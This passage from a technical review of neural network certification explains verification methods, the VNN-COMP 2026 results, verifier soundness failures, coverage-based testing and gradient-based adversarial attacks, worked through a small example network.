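is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to break the clause, and 1 otherwise. A network can add up one such expression per clause, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the inputs satisfy them all. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output that detects these. The expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) works, since it is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Asking whether some input makes the first output reach its maximum while the second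 stays at zero is then the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but no comparably short check exists for the claim that there are none.

Huang and colleagues note that complexity can also be measured by the number of inputs, which is often smaller than the number of hidden units. The problem is NP-complete on that measure too. Xiang and colleagues were pessimistic because the computation needed for verification typically grows exponentially with the size of a system, and systems were themselves growing exponentially. However, NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and many trained networks are far easier to verify than networks built to encode logical formulas.

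### One-sided guarantees from bounds

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to bound an output. It replaces every number in the network by a range and works forward one layer at a time:

1. In the example square, x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6.
2. x₁ + x₂ therefore runs from 0.6 to 1.4, and so does h₁.
3. x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.6, so h₂ runs from 0 to 0.6.
4. The margin h₁ − h₂ − 0.3 lies between 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.3 and 1.4 − 0 − 0.3 = 1.1.

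The range is correct, but it includes negative margins, so it proves nothing. The calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x₁. A margin of −0.3 would require x₁ to be 0.4 for the smallest h₁ and 0.8 for the largest h₂, but x₁ cannot have both values at once.

Interval arithmetic is a simple case of abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s for analysing programs without running them. The verifier encloses a complicated set of values in a simpler shape and calculates how the program transforms that shape. Huang and colleagues illustrate three shapes with the points (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The smallest box around them has an area of 4. Their zonotope, a symmetric shape that records some of the links between variables, has an area of 3. A general polyhedron can have the four points as its corners, which gives an area of 2. Tighter shapes give better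 bounds but take more computation.

Many current tools instead keep a linear formula above and below each unit, an approach known as linear bound propagation. In the example, the total z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6. Over that range the graph of the ReLU stays below the straight line joining its end points, so h₂ ≤ 0.75z + 0.15. Putting this into the margin gives

m ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.45

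The right-hand side is smallest at (0.4, 0.2), where it is 0. This is just enough, because the network outputs A when the margin is 0. The table compares the methods at any distance d between 0.1 and 0.25.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Bound at d = 0.2 | Largest distance proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.5 − 4d | −0.3 | 0.125 |
| Linear bounds | 0.6 − 3d | 0 | 0.2 |
| Exact solution | 0.5 − 2d | 0.1 | 0.25 |

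A maker using interval arithmetic could claim only half of the network's true robustness. The gap is usually larger in deep networks, because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimates.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes this looseness by dividing the problem. The verifier quickly computes a lower bound on the margin, and if the bound is not negative, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the problem into two smaller ones and repeats the process on each. It can split the range of an input, or it can split a ReLU into one case where the total is positive and one where it is negative.

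In the example, the natural split is on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ is at least x₂, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.1. Where x₁ is smaller, h₂ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.3 because x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.6 everywhere in the square. Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust. The proof needs the simplification in the first branch, because a verifier that kept using plain intervals there would still let h₂ range from 0 to 0.6, and its bound would remain −0.3.

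Huang and colleagues mention branch and bound in a single sentence, reporting a claim by Bunel and colleagues that SMT and MILP verifiers are special cases of it. Branch and bound has since become the dominant design for verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain that these verifiers differ mainly in how they bound the subproblems and choose the next split. They attribute the method's efficiency to graphics processors, which can do some or all of the computation.

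### Bounds that converge

Some methods keep an upper and a lower estimate of the smallest margin and narrow the gap until someone stops them. DeepGO, which Huang and colleagues helped to develop, does this with a Lipschitz constant. The example network's constant is 2, but a verifier without that exact value can multiply the steepest possible slopes of the two layers to get a safe overestimate of 4.

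Suppose it divides the square into smaller squares and runs the network at the centre of each. The lowest margin it finds is an upper estimate of the minimum. Subtracting 4 times the distance from a centre to the edge of its square gives a lower estimate.

| Number of squares | Distance from centre to edge | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
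| 16 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

After 16 squares the lower estimate is no longer negative and the proof is complete. The method does not use the network's internal structure, so the number of neurons hardly matters, but each halving multiplies the number of boxes by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. With 784 pixels, the first halving would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. DeepGO can therefore analyse large networks, but only if few of the inputs vary.

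DeepGame, another tool from the same group, treats the search for the nearest adversarial example as a game. One player chooses a feature of the picture, and the other alters pixels within it. Random sampling of moves gives upper bounds on the distance to that example, and an exhaustive search gives lower bounds.

### Statistical guarantees

Huang and colleagues list only two statistical approaches to verification. One, CLEVER, estimates a Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima. It works on large networks, but Huang and colleagues repeat machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow's objection that the result is only an estimate of a lower bound. On the example network, any sample gives the right constant because both pieces are equally steep. If a very steep piece filled a millionth of the region, the samples would probably miss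 it.

Their chapter on verification does not mention randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). This method does not analyse the original network f at all. It builds a new classifier g, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, then g returns the same label everywhere within L2 distance

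R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The formula works because moving the input moves all its noisy copies with it. The label changes soonest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and R is the distance at which the label would change in that worst case.

The example network can be smoothed at (0.6, 0.4) with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The nearest boundary is the line x₂ = 0.15, which is 2.5 standard deviations away. The noise crosses it about 0.62 per cent of the time, so p_A is 0.9938 and p_B is 0.0062. The radius is 0.05 × (2.5 + 2.5) = 0.25, which equals the true distance to the boundary because the boundary here is straight.

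Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the user counts the labels given to noisy copies of the input and takes a cautious estimate. If 1,000 copies all receive label A, then p_A is at least 0.9931 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and in a problem with two labels the radius is 2.46σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, which take a hundred times as much computation, the radius is 3.81σ, only 55 per cent larger.

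The method's main advantage is that f can have any size or structure. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and certified correct labels for 49 per cent of test images at an L2 distance of 0.5. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input, shifts each one by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The guarantee covers g, not f, so the maker would have to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the network many times for each decision.

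### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Huang and colleagues report that a verification method from 2010 handled networks with fewer than 10 neurons. By the time of their survey, methods that compute approximate bounds could handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, while leading networks had millions.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020, compares verifiers on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

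The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The tool combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and tunes the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten them. SuperSimple solved 1,551. It is a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting. The table shows the winner's results on seven benchmarks.

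| Benchmark | Parameters in the largest network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Wear of aircraft components | 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
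| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the original ACAS Xu queries took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes per query. The results on controllers are also encouraging for certification, because those properties cover every state in a bounded space, not just small balls around examples. But each controller has only two to six inputs.

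A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning verifier settled every query about VGG16 but left unsettled more than a third of those about transformers with under 76,000 parameters. Transformers contain products and other curved functions that are hard to bound tightly with straight lines. The VGG16 benchmark also has only 18 instances, some of which allow only one pixel to change.

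The overall figure of 94 per cent is flattering too. Those who propose benchmarks also choose the queries and time limits, and nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Without that benchmark, the winner's share is 91 per cent. The winner solved 38 of 60 instances on a deliberately difficult benchmark, which comes from six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN still left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unanswered. In many of the queries it did settle, the network failed the property being checked. One of the six networks labels 84 per cent of its test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66 per cent against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel.

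Newer competition rules also allow properties beyond local robustness. Version 2.0 of the specification format can describe properties that involve several runs of a network, such as monotonicity. In a new benchmark of 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, four tools refuted all 50.

### When verifiers are wrong

In the 2026 contest, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Eight of the 13 tools lost points this way. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 penalties, which its developers blamed on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner had one. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, which do not make an unsafe network look safe, so the number of false proofs is probably much lower.

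False proofs are harder to detect. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a counterexample if it works on the real network. If no tool produces one, they accept the claimed proof. SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs under this rule, although its author describes such results as unsound because the tool relies on sampling and optimisation.

The vision transformer benchmark is more troubling. The developers of α,β-CROWN built it and left out most instances for which an attack could find a counterexample. In 2023 a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every instance in the benchmark. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that these results were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the contest winner proved 123. ACT received full marks because no other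 tool refuted its results. Ladner and colleagues do not dispute them, and they may be correct, but ACT had 10 penalties on other benchmarks, and the contest cannot determine whether its proofs on this one are sound.

Zhou and colleagues devised a test for this situation. They train networks to give a wrong answer at a planted input while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. These two goals conflict, which makes training difficult. To keep the planted inputs hard to find, the researchers limit how wrong the network is at each one and train against attacks from several recent rounds, not just the latest. They then discard any planted input that a stronger attack can find, which leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these instances must have a bug, and the test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

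Verification can also fail through rounding errors, because computers store most real numbers only approximately. Huang and colleagues already warned that solvers may return answers outside the permitted region, and cited false results from Reluplex as a possible example. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), used such errors to efficiently find inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited errors inside a MILP solver. Bound propagation can avoid such failures by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

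Even with careful rounding, the mathematical network can differ from the program that runs on a chip. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of additions can also change the result, and parallel hardware may vary that order between runs. An attacker can build such a sum into a network and use its result as a switch, so that the mathematical network behaves well but the program reverses its labels on a particular machine. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested missed these switches. They argue that verification should target the deployed program, although that is a much harder computation.

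Rounding complicates the competition even without an attacker. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting a slightly different one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool's proof.

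### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program checks. For the example network such a proof needs only two cases, each starting from the assumption that the margin is negative:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then 2x₂ − 0.3 < 0. But x₂ is at least 0.2, so the left side is at least 0.1, a contradiction.
- If x₁ is smaller, then x₁ + x₂ − 0.3 < 0. But x₁ is at least 0.4 and x₂ at least 0.2, so the left side is at least 0.3, also a contradiction.

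The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole square and that the arithmetic in each is right. Its check does not depend on how the verifier found the split, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The drawback is that a large search may have millions of cases.

This would help an authority more than a good competition record, because the authority could trust a short checker without having to trust a large and changing verifier. The need is growing. The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, is a verifier that two developers built in two months with an AI coding agent. It had no penalties in the main track, but few people will want to certify an aircraft based on that record alone.

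Isac and colleagues published a verifier that produces proofs in 2022. Zhou and colleagues object that such proofs are tied to one base verifier and cannot be used to check others. A tool can still win the competition without producing proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. Even a checked proof would apply only to the mathematical network, not to its deployed version. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as one way to extend proofs to the deployed version, because its rounding errors have a known limit that a verifier can include in its bounds.

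## Does high test coverage show that a network is safe?

Verifiers leave many queries about large networks unsettled, so makers also test their networks. A tester needs some way to judge when a set of tests is good enough. Software engineers use coverage criteria for this. A coverage criterion sets a list of test objectives, such as running every line of a program, and coverage is the share of them that the tests meet:

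coverage = objectives met / all objectives

Huang and colleagues reason that high coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of a network's behaviour, so undetected bugs are less likely. They also report a suggestion that carmakers could match coverage criteria for networks to integrity levels, as they do for ordinary software. Experiments since 2019 have given little support to the reasoning that high coverage makes undetected bugs less likely.

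### Coverage in ordinary software

Statement coverage, the simplest criterion, requires tests that run every line of a program. For the most critical aviation software, testers use MC/DC, which also requires them to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with this decision:

(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
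|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Between them, tests 1 and 2 make every condition, and the decision, both true and false. A faulty program that ignored b would pass both, but it would fail test 4 by returning false instead of true. Only a > 3 changes between tests 2 and 3, only b = 0 between tests 3 and 4, and only c ≠ 4 between tests 1 and 4. The decision changes each time, so four tests are enough for three conditions.

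### Criteria for neural networks

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017. It is the share of hidden units that at least one test activates. A ReLU unit is activated when its output is positive. Huang's slides compare neuron coverage to statement coverage. A ReLU written as code has one line that runs only when its input is positive, so a test that activates the unit covers that line. Other researchers soon proposed more demanding criteria.

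| Criterion | Objectives | How tests meet an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Every hidden unit | A test activates the unit |
| Multisection coverage | Equal sections of each unit's output range in training | A test's output falls in the section |
| Boundary coverage | Every hidden unit | A test pushes the output above its highest value in training |
| Top-k coverage | Every hidden unit | In some test, the unit has one of the k highest outputs in its layer |
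| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs of units in neighbouring layers | Two tests show that switching the earlier unit alone goes with a switch in the later one |
| Safety coverage | Every on-off pattern of the hidden units | A test produces the pattern |
| Surprise coverage | Segments of a scale of novelty | A test's novelty falls in the segment |

*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adapts MC/DC to neural networks. Its sign-sign coverage treats a unit in one layer as the condition and a unit in the next layer as the decision. Two tests cover the pair if both units switch on or off from one test to the other while every other unit in the earlier layer keeps its state. Three variants replace one or both switches with a sufficiently large change in value. The criteria also apply to groups of units that together represent a feature.

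Surprise coverage compares a test with the training data. Let v(x) be the list of outputs in one layer for input x, and let X be the training set. One version measures surprise as

surprise(x) = −log( (1/|X|) × Σ K(v(x) − v(xᵢ)) )

where the sum runs over all training inputs xᵢ, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two lists are equal. Familiar inputs get low values and unusual ones high values. A tester divides the scale up to a chosen maximum into segments and tries to place a test in each, so that the suite ranges from ordinary inputs to strange ones.

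Huang writes in the slides that full neuron coverage is "too easy to reach", but that there are far too many on-off patterns to cover. Huang presents sign-sign coverage and its variants as a practical compromise.

### How tools generate tests

DeepXplore, the tool that came with neuron coverage, takes several networks trained for the same task and an input to which they all give some label c. It then uses gradients to change the input so as to increase

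(the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (one network's score for c) + λ₂ × (the output of a chosen neuron)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between making one network disagree with the rest and activating another neuron. The disagreement replaces an oracle, but it cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepXplore found thousands of wrong answers in driving systems.

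Fuzzing tools make many random changes to existing inputs. TensorFuzz, for example, guides these changes with a coverage measure that detects new internal states of the network. Its developers used it to find numerical errors and inputs for which a network and its compressed copy produced different results.

Random changes may never meet a particular objective. Concolic testing, whose name joins "concrete" and "symbolic", aims at one objective at a time:

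1. Run the existing tests and pick the unmet objective that is closest to being met. A unit with a total of −1 comes before one with a total of −100.
2. Hold the on-off pattern of the earlier layers fixed, so that the unit's total becomes a linear function of the input.
3. Use linear programming to find the smallest change to the input that makes the total positive.
4. Run the new input and check the answer with an oracle.

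In the example network, the second hidden unit has a total of −0.2 at the input (0.4, 0.6). The smallest L∞ change that activates it raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by just over 0.1 each. The new input is close to (0.5, 0.5), where the network still outputs A with a margin of about 0.7. The test achieves the tool's objective of activating the unit but does not reveal an error.

In Huang's slides, the concolic tool DeepConcolic reaches neuron coverage of 97 to 98 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while DeepXplore reaches 81 to 83 per cent. These figures measure coverage, not the number of errors found. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), DeepConcolic could test only classifiers in which information flows forward from layer to layer, so it could not test networks that output a number, such as a steering angle.

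Some test generators don't rely on coverage. DeepRoad, for example, uses generative networks to add rain and other weather to driving scenes. One of its rainy scenes led to the wrong turn that Huang and colleagues cite as unsafe behaviour. They consider ordinary adversarial attack algorithms sufficient to generate tests for simple criteria such as neuron coverage.

### Full coverage with a missed error

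The example network outputs A at (0.6, 0.4), where its two hidden units output 1 and 0.2, so this single test gives 100 per cent neuron coverage. At (0.6, 0.1) the margin is −0.1 and the network outputs B. If the true label there is A, the test has missed an error despite its full coverage.

In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) report the same problem in practice. They found corner-case behaviour that tests with 100 per cent neuron coverage had missed.

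More demanding criteria can fail in the same way. In the example network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so only the second unit can switch off and there are two possible on-off patterns. Suppose the tester adds the input (0.1, 0.15), for which B is the correct label. The second unit is off at this input and the margin is −0.05, so the two tests now cover both patterns. If the sign of the margin counts as the state of the output, they also meet the only sign-sign objective that can be met. The network answers both tests correctly but is still wrong at (0.6, 0.1), which has the same on-off pattern as (0.6, 0.4). A verifier would find this error because it calculates the smallest margin in each region, whereas a test checks only one point.

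Multisection coverage can do better here. If the training data fill the input square, the second unit's output ranges from 0 to 1. With ten sections, full coverage requires a test with x₁ − x₂ of at least 0.9, so x₂ is at most 0.1 and the network outputs B. This test exposes an error if the true label in that corner is A. The criterion helps because it requires a test in a part of the input space that the other tests missed.

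Huang and colleagues present coverage criteria as a way of supporting certification, but near the end of their survey they also raise doubts about them. An input to a conventional sequential program follows a single path through the code, whereas an input to a network activates many paths at once, which together determine the output. A single neuron usually cannot change the result by itself, so they conclude that neuron-based coverage "does not examine the actual functionality of DNNs". They suggest treating groups of neurons as the basic unit, and call for careful validation of the whole approach.

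### What the experiments found

Earlier studies had found many errors with high-coverage test suites, but Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that this was because the studies searched for adversarial examples, and that the high coverage probably contributed little. Some coverage criteria divide the space of a network's internal states into many small cells. In a preliminary exploration, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space but very few natural inputs.

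Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a much larger experiment. They trained 25 image classifiers from four families, on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks in all. They then compared eight coverage criteria with two measures of robustness, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

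Their correlation measure runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz measure. The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness was also weak, and was found on CIFAR-10 for a criterion that counts units with unusually high outputs.

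Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test images through every network in this comparison. The result is therefore about differences between networks, and cannot show whether a test suite with higher coverage finds more errors in a given network. The CLEVER score is also only an estimate.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether retraining on new tests helped more when those tests had raised coverage. They found no such link, and for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10 the correlation was negative. They point out that retraining can produce a rather different network, so it is not certain to bring an improvement the way fixing a bug in an ordinary program does.

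In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues varied the tests instead. They used two attack algorithms to alter images for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car. They gave both algorithms an extra term that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer, which raises neuron coverage. By changing the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each.

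They judged each suite by how many of its images the network misclassified, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the possible labels. Two attacks, eight networks and four thresholds for counting a neuron as active gave 64 possible correlations for each measure.

| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
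|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 | 21 |

Coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. On average, the unaltered images covered 86 per cent of neurons at the lowest threshold and 1.2 per cent at the highest. An authority can therefore learn little from a coverage figure unless the maker also reports the threshold.

The added term may have made coverage look worse than it is. Attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time on average without the term and 35 per cent of the time at its highest strength. Some of this drop probably occurred because the attack had to pursue two goals at once. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and did not prove a cause. They do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation and note similar doubts about code coverage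 in ordinary software.

Later work is also mostly negative. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found that many existing metrics are not very sensitive to how varied a test suite is or how many defects it finds. Yan and colleagues (2020) were more positive, reporting that structural and non-structural criteria complement each other.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises an objection that would apply even to a coverage criterion that tracked robustness well. High coverage implies that the tests exercise many of the features the network learned in training. If the training photographs contain no wheelchair users, for example, the network may have learned no feature for them, and a test set that also lacks them could still achieve full coverage. This may be the most damaging objection to using coverage for certification,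 because coverage would be least informative about the situations the developers forgot.

### Better measures of a test suite

Some criteria avoid this problem by counting situations instead of neurons. With quantitative projection coverage, which Huang and colleagues describe, the tester lists operating conditions such as weather, landscape and partly hidden pedestrians, and must include a set number of examples for combinations of them. Ten conditions with three possible values each have 59,049 full combinations, but only 405 pairs of values, so a tester can realistically cover every pair. An authority can read the list and object to what is missing, but the criterion does not measure coverage of any condition left off it.

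Input distribution coverage, from 2023, replaces the handwritten list with features that a generative network learns from data, and measures how many combinations of those features the tests cover. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues describe this measure's correlation with fault detection as strong.

Kim and colleagues examine neural coverage (NLC), another criterion, introduced in 2023. For each layer, NLC measures how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together, then it adds up the results across layers. It was designed to avoid arbitrary thresholds, but Kim and colleagues argue that it is not really a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower the score. If a single neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even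 though the original tests are still in the suite.

The inventors address this problem by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the score is 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found differences of up to 10.42 per cent between the highest and lowest scores. The last layer also contributed over 89 per cent of the total in every case. Since the score has no maximum, testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

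Coverage can also help testers decide which inputs to label. Labelling photographs costs more than collecting them, so a tester can rank unlabelled photographs by how much coverage each would add, or by how surprising it is, and have only the top of the list labelled. For this use, a criterion only has to help testers find errors sooner than random selection would. It does not have to show that few errors remain.

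### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects deliberately introduced changes. A tool makes many altered copies of a program, called mutants, and a suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests detects the change. The score is the share of mutants killed. For networks, tools can delete neurons, alter weights, put wrong labels in the training data or remove a layer before training.

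Changing the constant in the example network's margin from −0.3 to −0.4 creates a mutant. At (0.6, 0.4) the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the answer is still A and the mutant survives. At (0.6, 0.18) the margin falls from 0.06 to −0.04, so the answer changes and the test kills the mutant. Both inputs score the same on neuron coverage, but the second scores higher on mutation testing because it is near the boundary between labels.

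Kim and colleagues used this method to check an assumption that NLC's inventors made when evaluating it, which was that an ordinary test set should score higher than images altered by an attack that fails to change the network's answers. Kim and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 networks to imitate developers' mistakes, producing 101 mutants. The ordinary images killed 44 of them and the altered images killed 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it does not support the assumed ranking.

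For ordinary software, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that, of the criteria compared in earlier studies, mutation testing detected faults best, although no study had compared them all under the same conditions. It also notes that most studies based on artificial faults start from a program assumed to be correct. Mutation testing of networks has the same limitation because it treats the original network's answers as correct. A test suite can therefore kill every mutant of the example network even though the original is wrong at (0.6, 0.1).

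### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

The most recent reviews do not identify a criterion that reliably predicts real faults. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) covers 89 papers. Of those that generate tests, 36 counted the inputs that revealed errors, but only eight examined what coverage guidance itself contributed. Without that analysis, nobody can tell whether a tool found errors because of coverage or because it tried many altered inputs. Li and colleagues raised this objection in 2019. Guo and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage criteria, and consider it unresolved whether coverage-guided testing can serve as a foundation for quality assurance.

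A second difficulty is the choice of faults. Kim and colleagues write that work on coverage has dealt mainly with adversarial examples, and little or not at all with other faults, such as ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. Developers also count coding mistakes and badly chosen training settings as faults. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the criteria on real faults, but a comprehensive collection of these was still missing in 2026, and researchers still usually use artificial faults instead.

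*ADEPT* (2026) is a software framework that may make comparisons easier by running representative measures in the same way, including measures of network structure, inputs, decision boundaries and mutants. Researchers still report neuron coverage. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) lists it as a measure of a new test generator, alongside more direct measures of failure: the number of failures, the time needed to find each one and the variety of wrong labels.

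### Testing for more than robustness

The testing methods in the Huang survey concern only local robustness. Zhang and colleagues define a bug as any difference between the required and actual behaviour of a learned system, which allows many more kinds of test. They consider correctness, robustness, fairness, privacy, efficiency, security, interpretability and whether a model's complexity suits its data, but few of the papers they collected test privacy or efficiency.

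Fairness is easier to test than correctness in one respect, because a tester can change only an applicant's gender and see whether the decision changes, without knowing which decision was right. Zhang and colleagues cite Themis, a tool that found discrimination by gender, marital status or race affecting up to 77.2 per cent of the individuals in the datasets examined. An authority can learn something specific about how a system behaves from such a result, but not from a percentage of activated neurons.

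Zhang and colleagues also look for bugs outside the trained network, in the data, the training program and the software library that program uses. Structural coverage of the network does not measure how well these parts have been tested. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing each part because faults spread easily from one to another.

They divide testing into offline work before deployment and online work afterwards. Offline tests rely on historical data that often doesn't represent future inputs, and miss problems such as lost data and delayed calls between systems. Online methods include monitoring the running system for violations of its requirements, and A/B testing, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. In a car or an aircraft, A/B testing would expose people to a model whose safety is still in question, though it may suit a website.

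## What do attacks and defences add to certification?

A tester who measures coverage tries to exercise a network widely, whereas an attacker needs only one input that the network gets wrong. A successful attack disproves local robustness at one input, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust there. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that defending is harder than attacking, because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

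Attacks give a certifier an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly throughout the norm ball. If a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack produces adversarial examples for 40 of those, its accuracy under attack is 50 per cent. Its true robust accuracy cannot be higher than that, but it may be much lower.

### Following the gradient

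Most attacks use the loss J(x, y), the number that training tries to reduce. It is large when the network gives the correct label y a low score. A developer lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises with each input number. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses it for a single step:

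x̂ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Every input number moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, or stays put if its gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. It starts at a random point in B, the norm ball of radius ε around x, and repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj_B(xᵢ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(xᵢ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj_B moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it.

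Near the input (0.6, 0.4), the example network has a margin of 2x₂ − 0.3. Lowering x₂ therefore raises the loss, and changing x₁ has no effect. One FGSM step with ε = 0.26 moves the input to (0.6, 0.14), where the margin is −0.02 and the label changes to B. A step of 0.25 brings the margin to exactly 0, and the label is still A. The attack succeeds just beyond the safe distance of 0.25, but its failure at 0.25 does not prove that the network is safe up to that distance. The proof required a limit on the slope throughout the ball.

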